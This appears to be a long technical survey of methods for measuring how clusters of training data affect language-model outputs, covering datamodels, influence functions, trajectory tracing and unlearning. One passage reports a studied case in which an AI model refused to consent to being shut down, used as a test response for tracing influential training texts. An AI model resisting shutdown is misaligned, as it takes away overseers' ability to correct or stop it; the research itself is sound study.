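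No choice of p makes a linear function exact here. Any score that depends on which clusters are present is the sum of a constant, a term for each cluster, a term for each pair, a term for each triple and so on. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) used such an expansion in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* to work out exactly what a linear datamodel learns. It captures only the constant and the single-cluster terms. In the bridge example, it misses the term for the pair B and C, which at p = 0.5 makes it wrong by exactly 1.5 for each of the 16 possible training sets.

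A developer could add a term for each pair of clusters to the fit. With 24 clusters that means 276 extra terms, which is perhaps manageable, but with 576 clusters it means 165,600.

### The linear datamodeling score

A linear datamodel is one way to get a set of weights, and faster methods produce weights of their own. To compare them, researchers commonly use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* introduced. Let τ_C be the weight that a method gives to cluster C. The test draws m random subsets S_1, …, S_m of the training data, all the same size, and trains a model on each. Then

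LDS = rank correlation between v(S_j) and Σ_{C in S_j} τ_C, over j = 1, …, m

where v(S_j) is the actual response score. The rank correlation is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed. Researchers usually calculate the LDS for many outputs and report the average. *TRAK* puts the number of trained models needed at 100 to 500, so even checking a fast method takes a lot of retraining.

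The sum in the formula assumes that a group's effect is the total of its members' effects. *TRAK* defends this assumption on the ground that the vast majority of attribution methods already make it, explicitly or implicitly. But it means that the LDS doesn't measure how accurately a method estimates removal effects. Over all 16 training sets in the bridge example, the datamodel weights for p = 0.5 give a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual scores, while the true removal effects, used as weights, give only 0.57. A method that got every removal effect right would therefore score lower on the LDS than one that got B and C wrong by 3 each. The direct way to test what happens when one cluster disappears is to remove clusters and retrain.

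### Early estimates for language models

The first large retraining study of language models, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), looked at single documents. It defines a document as memorised if a model predicts its text well only after training on it. The researchers took about 2 million documents from each of three collections. For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. The memorisation score was the difference between the two groups' average accuracy in predicting the document's tokens.

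To find out how many models the method needs, they divided the 400 models into separate sets and compared the document rankings each set produced. With 96 models per set, the rankings already agreed closely.

Zhang and colleagues used the same models to measure how much each training document affected predictions on other texts. The largest effects came from near-identical copies, such as the same news story at two web addresses, and moderate effects came from different reports of the same event. A typical test document showed almost no effect from any single training document, which is further evidence for working with groups of documents.

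Among documents with at least one near-duplicate, those with more copies tended to have lower memorisation scores, with a correlation of −0.39. The formula from the bridge example explains why redundancy has this effect here as well. If ten documents gave the opening date and each had a 25 per cent chance of being in the training set, each would have a weight of only 6 × 0.75⁹ ≈ 0.45.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small even then, and training made 60 passes over the data, far more than is usual for large language models, so they probably memorised much more than a normal model would. Zhang and colleagues also broke down the scores by web domain, but they didn't remove whole domains, so the effect of doing that is unknown.

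Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, avoided retraining altogether. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved during training, called checkpoints. Their method comes from econometrics, where it is known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in score for texts in the batch) − (change in score for held-out texts)

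Both changes cover the period from just before the model trained on the batch to some later checkpoint. Suppose the average log-probability of the batch's texts rises by 10, while that of texts the model never trained on rises by 7. The model would presumably have improved by 7 on the batch without training on it, so the estimated effect of training on it is 3. This assumes that the two sets of texts would have followed parallel trends if the model had not trained on the batch, which is plausible because Pythia's developers shuffled the data.

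Unlike retraining, the method estimates effects on one particular model rather than an average over seeds. Lesci and colleagues found that larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, and that by the end of the first pass through the data, the most recent batches had the strongest remaining effect. But they measured the effect of texts on the model's predictions of those same texts. Measuring the effect of a publisher's archive on the bridge response would be much harder. The archive's documents are scattered throughout training, so there is no "before" and "after", and it isn't clear which other response would have followed a parallel trend.

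### Small models as stand-ins

Another way to save compute is to run the experiments on small models and assume that a large model would respond to the data in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, using language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten datasets. Six each came from a single kind of source, such as Wikipedia or books, and the other four came from methods for selecting useful training data. They checked whether a dataset that gave a small model a low loss on some test text also gave the largest model a low loss.

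The match was mostly very good for models with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less compute to train than the largest. The table gives R², which is 1 if the large model's losses are an exact linear function of the small model's and 0 if there is no linear relation.

| Test text | R² between small and large models |
|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.99 |
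| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.65 |

The smallest models, with 370 times less compute, also did poorly on TriviaQA. On two benchmarks, small models were useful proxies for larger ones even though their answers were no better than guessing. Their loss responded to the training data before their accuracy did.

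At this ratio, the 165 runs for 100 clusters would take less compute than training the large model once. But the changes in this experiment, such as replacing Wikipedia with academic papers, shift the loss a lot, and a small model can easily rank such large differences correctly. Removing one cluster out of a hundred shifts the loss much less, so a high R² across ten very different datasets is weak evidence that a small model would rank those hundred clusters correctly. Effects on single responses are also harder to predict than average effects. The match held for the great majority of individual HellaSwag items but was much less reliable for SQuAD items.

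Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself, but only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, weights from a model 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of 0.19 for the large model, compared with 0.21 for weights from the large model itself. The scores are close, but 0.21 is already low, so there was little room for the smaller model to do worse.

The checkpoint study by Lesci and colleagues found a similar result. The memorisation patterns of Pythia's 410-million-parameter model had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the 12-billion model. For the 70-million model the correlation was only 0.24, though they note that the smallest Pythia models had unstable training, which may partly explain the low correlation.

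For the bridge response, a small model might never learn the date. Removing both B and C would then hardly change its score, and someone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the reference works didn't matter. Small stand-in models are probably more reliable for style and general subject matter than for rare facts.

### Checking someone else's estimates

If only large companies can afford these experiments, everyone else has to trust their numbers, including people whose payment depends on those numbers. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) presents a procedure that lets an outsider check a company's attribution weights with far fewer training runs than it took to produce them.

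The outsider could simply train some models on random subsets and see how well the company's weights predict their scores. But this gives the size of the error without showing how small it could have been. Suppose a company halves every weight to halve its payments. In the bridge example with p = 0.5, the mean squared error rises from 2.25 to about 3.6 (if the company adjusts the constant so that the average prediction stays right). An outsider who sees only 3.6 can't tell whether the company cheated or the scores are just hard to predict. So the procedure compares the company's error with that of the best possible linear fit:

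1. The outsider sends the company a long list of random subsets, with a seed for each.
2. The company trains a model on each subset and returns the models along with its weights.
3. The outsider retrains a small secret selection of these models and rejects everything if any of them doesn't match.
4. From the returned models, the outsider estimates the error of the company's weights and the lowest error that any linear function could achieve. Saunshi and colleagues had already found a way to estimate this minimum without fitting the function.
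5. If the gap between the two errors is larger than an agreed tolerance ε, the outsider rejects the weights.

Karchmer and colleagues prove that a company that submits bad weights will fail the check with high probability, however much compute it has. The number of models the outsider must train doesn't depend on how many items the company is scoring, but it grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance quadruples it. Checking the weights therefore takes far fewer training runs than estimating them from scratch when there are a million separate documents, but it may take just as many when there are only 24 clusters. The outsider also needs the training data and enough compute to retrain the full model several times, which rules out most writers and publishers.

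The guarantee covers how well the weights fit, but a good linear fit can still mislead. In the bridge example, the best weights for p = 0.5 would pass even though they give B an effect of 3 and removing B changes nothing. The best weights for p = 0.9 would also pass. A company that paid by weight could therefore cut the payment for each reference work from 3 to 0.6 by specifying p = 0.9 in the contract, and every check would still confirm that it had calculated the weights honestly.

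### Models with removable parts

The methods so far try to estimate a cluster's contribution after training has mixed it with the others. A developer can instead keep the contributions separate from the start. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built *FlexOlmo*, a language model that stores each data owner's contribution in its own set of parameters, which anyone running the model can switch off.

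FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model with several interchangeable sub-networks (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public data. Each data owner gets a copy of this model, adds one new expert, and trains only that expert and its router entry. The developers then combine all the experts into one model. They trained experts on seven datasets in their experiment, including news, code and Reddit posts. A user can switch off a dataset by deleting its expert and router entry.

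The separation reduced quality somewhat, but less than one might expect. In a smaller version with four experts, FlexOlmo's average benchmark score was 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts, trained on all the data together, scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much. When Shi and colleagues switched off the news expert in the full model, the model got worse at writing news but performed about the same on unrelated tasks.

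In the basic version of the model, deleting the news expert is equivalent to never having trained on the news data, though this depends on how the developers put the model together. The public part was finished before the news expert existed, and the other experts were trained without it, so deleting it leaves exactly the model the developers would have had if the news owner had never taken part. This gives the true removal effect without retraining or approximation. Combinations are also easy to test. Seven experts allow 128 versions of the model, and scoring a response under all of them would reveal a pair like B and C.

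The best-scoring version doesn't quite have this property, because it includes an extra step that adjusts the whole router using public documents the developers chose for their resemblance to the owners' private data. After the news expert is removed, the news dataset still slightly influences the rest of the router, because it helped determine which documents the router trained on. Repeating the step without the documents selected for the news owner would remove this influence. The step raised the average score only from 51.3 to 52.4, so a developer who wanted exact removal could reasonably skip it.

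Removing a dataset exactly also doesn't remove information that appears elsewhere in the training data. If reference work B has its own expert and C is in the public data, the model will still give the bridge's opening date after someone switches off B's expert. Shi and colleagues designed their datasets not to overlap, and used a classifier to remove news from their public web data. But copies of real publishers' articles appear all over the web, and the part of the model trained on public data can't be switched off.

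The results also apply only to models built this way. In ordinary training, what a model learns from one document changes how it learns from the next, whereas FlexOlmo's experts never learn from each other's data. Deleting an expert therefore doesn't reliably show what the same dataset does in a jointly trained model. And the owners have to choose the clusters before training starts, so a FlexOlmo model with an expert for news can't show how much one newspaper contributed.

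OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025), a position paper from a privacy technology organisation, proposes taking this separation much further. It calls for "attribution-based control", which would let data owners decide which of a model's predictions their data may support. It argues that ordinary training makes this impossible because it adds contributions together, just as someone who sees only the total 7 can't tell whether it came from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. It suggests letting the model share widespread knowledge, such as grammar, while storing facts from particular sources separately so that their owners can withdraw them.

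Retraining a model without a source can show what that source contributed, even though the finished model's parameters can't, just as redoing a sum without one of its numbers shows what that number added. The proposal rests on three assumptions that OpenMined lists as still needing tests: that a network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, that it can divide the source-specific part by owner, and that it can combine the parts efficiently. FlexOlmo is decent evidence for the last two, at least with seven large datasets. It did not try to separate common from source-specific knowledge, which is hard because a fact repeated in two reference works and a hundred web pages, such as the date of a bridge, belongs to no single source.

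## Estimating effects from gradients

Developers usually train a large model only once and without separate experts they can switch off, so they have to estimate the effects of training data from the finished model. An influence function uses the model's gradients to predict how its responses would change if some of the training data had been given more or less weight. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

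### Deriving the influence function

Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss on document i, and L(θ) the average loss over all N documents. The derivation assumes that training found the parameters θ* that make L as small as possible. It has five steps:

1. Give every document in cluster C an extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε · Σ_{i in C} ℓ_i(θ). Setting ε to 0 gives the original training run. Setting it to −1/N cancels the cluster's share of the average, which is the same as removing the cluster.
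2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for any ε the best parameters satisfy ∇L(θ) + ε · Σ_{i in C} ∇ℓ_i(θ) = 0.
3. Change ε slightly from 0 and work out how the parameters must move to keep this equation true. Differentiating gives H · dθ/dε + g_C = 0. Here g_C is the sum of the loss gradients of the documents in C, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. So dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_C.
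4. Assume that the parameters keep moving at this rate all the way to ε = −1/N. Removing the cluster then shifts them by δ = (1/N) · H⁻¹ g_C.
5. Multiply the shift by ∇v, the gradient of the response score, to predict the change in the score. The removal effect is the score with the cluster minus the score without it, so the sign flips:

removal effect of C ≈ −(1/N) · ∇v · H⁻¹ g_C

The gradient g_C describes how the cluster's loss depends on each parameter, and ∇v does the same for the response score. If the two point in opposite directions, lowering the cluster's loss raises the score, and the estimate tends to be positive. H measures how steeply the average loss curves in each direction. Removing C moves the parameters less in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving far in those directions would sharply raise the loss on the other documents. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts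 for this by making the estimated movement small in steep directions and large in nearly flat ones. The factor 1/N appears because each document contributes one Nth of the average.

A model with one parameter illustrates the formula. The data are five ones and five zeros, θ is their fitted mean, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The mean is 0.5, H is 1, and the loss gradient for a one is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The formula predicts that removing a single one changes the mean by −0.5/10 = −0.05. The true change, from 5/10 to 4/9, is about −0.056.

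### Why the estimates add up and the effects don't

Since g_C is a sum over documents, the estimate for a cluster is exactly the sum of the estimates for its members. This comes from the straight line in step 4. Real effects needn't add up, as the ten numbers already show:

| Ones removed | True change in the mean | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.056 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.214 | −0.15 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

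The prediction for removing all five ones is only half the true change. Removing them halves the data, so each remaining number counts twice as much in the average, but the formula still divides by ten. Dividing by the number of remaining observations would make every row exact. This error is small when the cluster is a small share of the data. For a cluster with a thousandth of the documents, it would be about 0.1 per cent in this model.

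Redundancy causes an error that doesn't shrink with the cluster's share. In the bridge example, the model can learn the opening date from either reference work, B or C. If either had slightly less weight, the model would still produce the date, so the estimate for each is about 0. The estimate for the two together is the sum, also about 0, when the true effect is 6. Even the newspaper archive A, which has a true effect of 2, can get an estimate near 0 if half of its notices would have taught the style just as well. The formula measures the slope at full weight, which can be near 0 even if the score drops sharply at lower weights.

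*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared predicted and actual effects for many types of groups in real datasets. The two correlated surprisingly well, although the absolute and relative errors were often large. Similarly, in the table above, every prediction is too small but the removals are in the right order. However, Koh and colleagues showed that this correlation depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general. A predicted ranking of clusters can easily be wrong if some are much more redundant than others.

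In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2020), Basu, You and Feizi tried to correct the size of the estimates by adding the next term of the expansion, which replaces the straight line in step 4 with a curve. For the removal of all five ones, this changes the prediction from −0.25 to −0.375, which is closer to −0.5. But Heo, Yun and colleagues note in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) that the method did worse on non-linear models. They argue that a neural network's best parameters may not change smoothly with ε, which makes the extra term unreliable.

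Heo and colleagues keep the straight line for the parameters and add a curve for the response instead. If f is the loss on the response (the response score with its sign flipped) and H_f is the Hessian of f, then

removal effect of C ≈ ∇f · δ + ½ · δ · H_f δ

The first term is the standard estimate. Since δ is a sum over documents, the second is a sum over pairs of documents. A pair usually adds a positive amount if removing either document would shift the parameters in a similar way, as far as the response is concerned. Removing two similar documents therefore has a larger effect than the sum of their standard estimates. Adding data instead changes the sign of the first term but not the second, so a near-copy of something already chosen helps less.

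They tested this on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. They built groups of similar examples, retrained from scratch without each group, and measured the change in average loss on test data. The standard estimate's rank correlation with the true effects ranged from strong to almost zero. Adding the pair term gave the highest correlation in all six cases and raised it by as much as 0.67. Adding Basu and colleagues' term gave unstable results.

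A larger experiment used the same idea to choose data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. For each of seven tasks, the program picked 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000. The average score was 66.9 with the pair term, 63.0 with random examples and 57.3 with the standard estimate. On grade-school maths problems, the model scored only 19.4 with the standard estimate's choices, compared with 46.8 with random ones, probably because the top-ranked examples were so alike. This is good evidence that ignoring overlap does harm, but the experiment only tested adding data. The tests that removed data and retrained the model all used small models.

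Any error in δ also carries over to the correction. Suppose the response score in the ten-number example is the negative of the loss on a new 1. Removing all five 1s raises that loss by 0.375. The standard estimate is 0.125, and adding the pair term raises it only to 0.156, because δ is still half of what it should be. For reference works B and C, δ is close to zero, so the pair term is too, and neither formula recovers the missing 6.

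### Making the calculation feasible

H has a row and a column for every parameter. With a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill about 4 million terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it would be harder still. Even with unlimited hardware, H may have no inverse. A large network usually has many equally good sets of parameters, so in some directions the loss doesn't curve at all. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and at that point the curvature can be negative.

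*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaced H with G + λI. Here G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation to H whose curvature is never negative, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number called the damping. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, dividing by it multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by 1,000. With a damping of 0.1, the factor is only about 10.

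Bae and colleagues had already shown that, with this replacement, the formula approximates the result of a different experiment, known as the proximal Bregman response function. In that experiment, someone adjusts the finished model to do slightly worse on a document while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. This is closer to making a trained model forget the document than to training a new model without it.

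Even G is too large to write down. Fortunately, the formula needs only the product of its inverse with ∇v, which a program can calculate once for each response and then multiply by the gradients of any number of documents. Older methods approximate this product iteratively, often with thousands of steps, each at least as much work as a gradient calculation. Grosse and colleagues instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which builds a compact version of G that is easy to invert:

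1. Treat the network's weight matrices as independent, so that G splits into one block per matrix.
2. For a single token, a weight matrix's gradient is the product of two lists of numbers, the inputs to the layer and the gradient with respect to its outputs. Assume that these vary independently. Two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients, then determine the block.
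3. Find the principal directions of the two small matrices. Pairing them gives the principal directions of the whole block.
4. Measure how much the gradients vary along each of these directions, so that the result relies less on the independence assumption. This is the eigenvalue correction.
5. To apply the inverse, express ∇v in these directions, divide each entry by the measured variation plus λ, and convert back.

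For example, a weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million entries, and its block of G has about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries. The two small matrices together have 272 million.

In tests on small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC approximated the proximal Bregman response about as well as the usual iterative method and was orders of magnitude faster. Both were more accurate than multiplying gradients together without accounting for curvature. But Grosse and colleagues checked the approximation only against the forgetting experiment, not against retraining.

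Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which gives a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Dot products between the short lists are close to those between the full gradients, and the Hessian needs only as many rows as a short list has entries. *TRAK* uses this method. A variant projects the two lists in step 2 separately. Cutting each to 64 numbers reduces the gradient of the 64-million-entry matrix to 4,096 numbers. Grosse and colleagues doubted that projecting to few dimensions would work well for influence functions, because multiplying by the inverse Hessian makes most directions about equally important, and a short list can't represent them all.

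Both methods still require the gradients of the training documents, and calculating these for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. One shortcut is to consider only documents that share many words with the prompt and response. Grosse and colleagues kept the top 10,000 in some experiments, but warned that this biases the results. The bias would be especially large for a cluster like archive A, because most of its notices share the bridge response's style but not its words. As an alternative, the researchers scanned unfiltered text and scored many responses in one pass.

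Clusters greatly reduce the storage needed. Suppose the projected gradient has 4,096 numbers for each of 100 weight matrices, at two bytes per number. Storing it for a billion documents takes about 820 terabytes. But a cluster's estimated effect is the sum of its documents' estimated effects, so a developer with 100 clusters can add the gradients within each cluster during the scan and keep only the totals, which take 82 megabytes. The developer then can't regroup the documents without scanning them again.

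Scanning a random sample of each cluster and scaling up the result would save even more computation, but influence is so unevenly distributed that the sample could miss a handful of documents on which the cluster's total depends. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the response. For three of the responses in the 52-billion-parameter model, the curves that Grosse and colleagues fitted to the largest influence values had infinite variance.

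### What influential texts look like in larger models

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Nobody had previously applied them to a model with more than about 300 million parameters. For most experiments, the researchers scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each.

As the models grew, the most influential texts shared fewer words with the response and related more to its meaning. In one response, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. The smallest model's top texts only shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. The largest model's top text was a science fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay, followed by a passage about a man struggling to survive in a desert. For a maths problem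 about selling clips, the smallest model's top text (after some that only repeated words) was a legal document about clips in a lift, while the largest model's top texts worked through mathematical problems.

Influence also crossed languages more easily in larger models. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish. The ten English texts with the most influence on the original exchange had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Clusters based on shared wording therefore probably capture less of what matters in a large model than in a small one.

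The results were different for simple facts. For a question about how economists measure inflation, the top 100 texts often contained the answer at every model size, but adding another copy of one such text to the largest model's training data would have made the response only an estimated 6 per cent more likely.

The estimates were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues wrote test sentences about an invented country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had a strong influence on a response that used the same order. Sentences that put the name first had much less influence, no more than sentences that left out the office. A reference work that gives the bridge's date before its name might therefore get a very low score, even though it contains the right fact. Grosse and colleagues note that the model might still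 learn from such a sentence in ways that the approximation misses.

They describe several other limits. A linear approximation around the finished model can't represent how training built the network's more complex mechanisms. They analysed only pretrained models, although the responses they studied mostly came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. They also searched only part of the corpus, so they may have missed more influential texts.

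They also left out the attention parameters, which carry information between token positions, and analysed only the layers that process each position separately. In a small model from *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), leaving out attention parameters lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

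It is also hard to tell from reading the top texts whether the method works. Crowdworkers found most of them relevant to the responses, but removing a relevant text might not change anything. Matlin and colleagues note that EK-FAC also produced the document scores that were a poor guide to reducing toxicity in the experiment by Coalson and colleagues.

### Following the training path

An influence function looks only at the finished model. Other methods retrace the training run, so they don't need to assume that it reached a minimum. Suppose a document appears in the batch at step t. If it had been missing, the parameters after that step would have been slightly different, and each later step would have shrunk, stretched or turned that difference. For plain gradient descent,

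removal effect ≈ −η_t · ∇v · (I − η_T H_T) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1} H_{t+1}) · g_t

where g_t is the document's share of the batch gradient, T is the last step, and η and H are the step size and Hessian at each step. With one parameter, a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step keeps 90 per cent of the difference. After 20 steps only 12 per cent is left. For a cluster, the program adds up the effects of all its documents at all the steps where they appear.

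Calculating this product exactly takes a lot of compute and memory, and three methods handle it differently. TracIn (Pruthi and colleagues, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, 2020) leaves the product out. At each of several saved checkpoints, it multiplies the document's gradient by the response's gradient and the step size, and adds up the results. SOURCE (Bae and colleagues, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, 2024) divides the run into a few segments and uses average gradients and curvature for each. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, *MAGIC*, 2025) differentiates through the whole training run, working backwards from the response score to the weight of every document.

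| Method | What it stores | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | The final parameters and a compact approximation of the curvature | Training ended near a minimum, or the forgetting experiment is a good substitute for retraining |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | Later steps leave a document's effect unchanged, and the checkpoints represent the steps between them |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints and approximate curvature for each segment | Gradients and curvature stay roughly constant within a segment |
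| MAGIC | The data order, the random seed and enough saved states to replay the run | The run is exactly repeatable, and the score changes smoothly with the data weights |

MAGIC makes the fewest approximations, but it has to repeat the backward calculation for every response. It calculates the derivative exactly but still extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to complete removal. Its estimate for a cluster is the sum of the estimates for the cluster's documents, so if the score is flat around full weight for both B and C, MAGIC will estimate their joint effect as zero. All of these methods describe one particular run, so estimating the average over seeds requires repeating the calculation for several runs.

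In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured where the errors in such methods come from. They removed single examples from single training steps, continued training, and compared the true change in loss with the estimate. One large source of error was assuming the wrong optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Removing an example changes these averages too, so its effect carries over into later steps in a way the formula ignores.

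AdamW-influence addresses this by tracking how the change spreads through both the parameters and the running averages. The table shows rank correlations between the estimated and true effects for two language models.

| Model and training data | Step size | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
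| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction improved the result in every setting tested. The largest relative gain was 500 per cent, for a small image classifier with a large step size, but the correlation there rose only from 0.015 to 0.090.

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the step size and with the number of steps still to come, since each step adds error. Near the end of training, the ranking of examples within a batch was almost perfect. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples will have large errors. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors in small image classifiers. They recommend looking only a few steps ahead when using the scores to choose training data,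 and fewer still if the steps are large.

An auditor who wants to explain a finished model can't follow that advice, because nearly all of the training run comes after a document used early in pretraining. These results suggest the estimates will be worst for such documents. The largest model in the study had about a billion parameters, so how bad the problem gets in a long pretraining run is unknown.

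### Running the methods at larger scale

A case study in *Usable XAI* (2024) later applied EK-FAC to four open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters. It gave each model the first three sentences of a document from its fine-tuning data, had it write a continuation, and checked whether that document ranked among the most influential. This tests whether the method can find the text a prompt came from, which is easier than predicting what the model would write if it hadn't been trained on that text. TrackStar, another gradient method, traces facts back to pretraining data.

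Much of the recent progress is in software. Bergson, a 2026 library by Quirke and colleagues, saves full or projected gradients so that later questions about the same model don't require another pass through the data. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that records gradients during an existing training run without changes to the training code. For each layer and operation, the library stores the gradient either in full or as the two lists that EK-FAC uses, whichever takes less computation. Both forms are exact, so this choice adds no error.

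Liu and colleagues report that their library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor and could handle models with 110 billion parameters on four GPUs, about twice the size of the largest model in the 2023 study. But each of these speed tests scored only 512 training sequences, while Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million, or about 20,000 times as many. The main remaining obstacle is therefore the number of training documents rather than fitting a very large model into memory. Faster software also doesn't reduce the errors that come from treating a cluster's effect as the sum of its documents' individual effects.

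## Estimating effects by making a trained model learn or forget

A developer can change a finished model and measure the result instead of predicting the change from gradients. Unlearning is extra training that tries to make a model behave as if some data had not been in its training set. To estimate a cluster's removal effect, the developer unlearns the whole cluster from a copy of the model and measures how far the response score falls. Unlike an influence function's estimate, this one doesn't have to equal the sum of the individual effects of the cluster's documents.

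### Forgetting a cluster

The simplest way to unlearn a cluster is to run the training rule in reverse. Ordinary training moves the parameters downhill on the loss, and gradient ascent moves them uphill:

θ_new = θ_old + η · ∇L_C(θ_old)

Here L_C is the loss on a batch from cluster C. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) updated a model on examples from each dataset in this way and measured how much its loss on test text changed.

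Gradient ascent may not produce the target model, which is one retrained without the cluster for the same number of steps. Ascent makes the cluster's text less likely instead of just leaving it out of training, and the rule doesn't specify when to stop. Suppose a developer unlearns reference work B in the bridge example. Ascent lowers the probability of the opening date in B's entry, and the model may stop giving the date at all, so B's estimate could be close to 6. The true removal effect is 0, because C also gives the date.

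Murata and colleagues guard against this with a loss that has two parts:

loss = forgetting term + λ · preservation term

The preservation term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the remaining data, and λ sets its weight. In the bridge example, it would help preserve the model's prediction of the date in C's entry, which should move B's estimate back towards 0.

Murata and colleagues' forgetting term trains the model towards other data instead of using ascent. To make an image model forget horses, for example, they give it a noisy picture of a horse and train it to remove the noise in a way that leads towards similar pictures from other classes. In its exact form, this has the same optimum as training on the other classes alone. They use a simplified version, with only the ten nearest pictures and 20 passes over the data instead of the 2,400 in a full training run, so the unlearned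 model isn't guaranteed to match one retrained on the other classes. For models that take text prompts, the forgetting term applies to prompts that describe the unwanted style. The model learns to respond to these as the original would to the same subject in another style.

### Agreement with retrained models

Murata and colleagues tested only image diffusion models. They first trained a model on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then retrained it leaving out one class at a time, and separately unlearned each class from the original model. For 2,048 generated pictures, they checked whether unlearning and retraining identified the same class as the most influential. They repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model they had fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles, and estimated the effects of 16 styles on 320 pictures.

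| Method | Same top class, CIFAR-10 | Time | Same top style, Stable Diffusion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 72.7% | 2 hours | 45.6% | 9 hours |
| DAS (gradients) | 71.6% | 35 hours | – | – |
| Image similarity | 66.2% | under a minute | 33.8% | under a minute |
| Guessing | 10% | – | 6.3% | – |
| Retraining | the target | 208 hours | the target | 46 hours |

Unlearning and DAS, a gradient method for diffusion models, were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10, so unlearning's main advantage there was speed. Agreement with retraining was much weaker below first place, and the rank correlation was 0.27 across the ten classes and 0.24 across the 16 styles. Some of the disagreement may come from the retrained models, because there was only one for each class or style, and its scores include random variation between seeds. A second set of retrained models would show how much agreement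 is possible.

### Running the question backwards

A developer can also start from the response. The reverse method briefly trains the finished model on the response, or away from it, and measures which training documents' losses change. *Forward-INF*, a workshop paper from 2023, presented an early form. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, developed it further. For clusters, it has three steps:

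1. Copy the model and take a few gradient steps that make the response less likely.
2. Calculate the loss on each training document under the original model and under the changed copy.
3. Add up the increases within each cluster. A large total suggests that the cluster made the response likelier.

By default, Ko and colleagues train the model to make the response less likely, because a well-trained model often predicts it well already and further training on it would change little.

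For small steps, both directions give the same number. As in the influence formula, g_C is the gradient of the cluster's loss and ∇v is the gradient of the response score. M is a matrix that rescales each step, such as the inverse Hessian.

- Unlearning the cluster moves the parameters by η · M g_C, so the response score falls by −η · ∇v · M g_C.
- Unlearning the response moves the parameters by −η · M ∇v, so the cluster's loss rises by −η · g_C · M ∇v.

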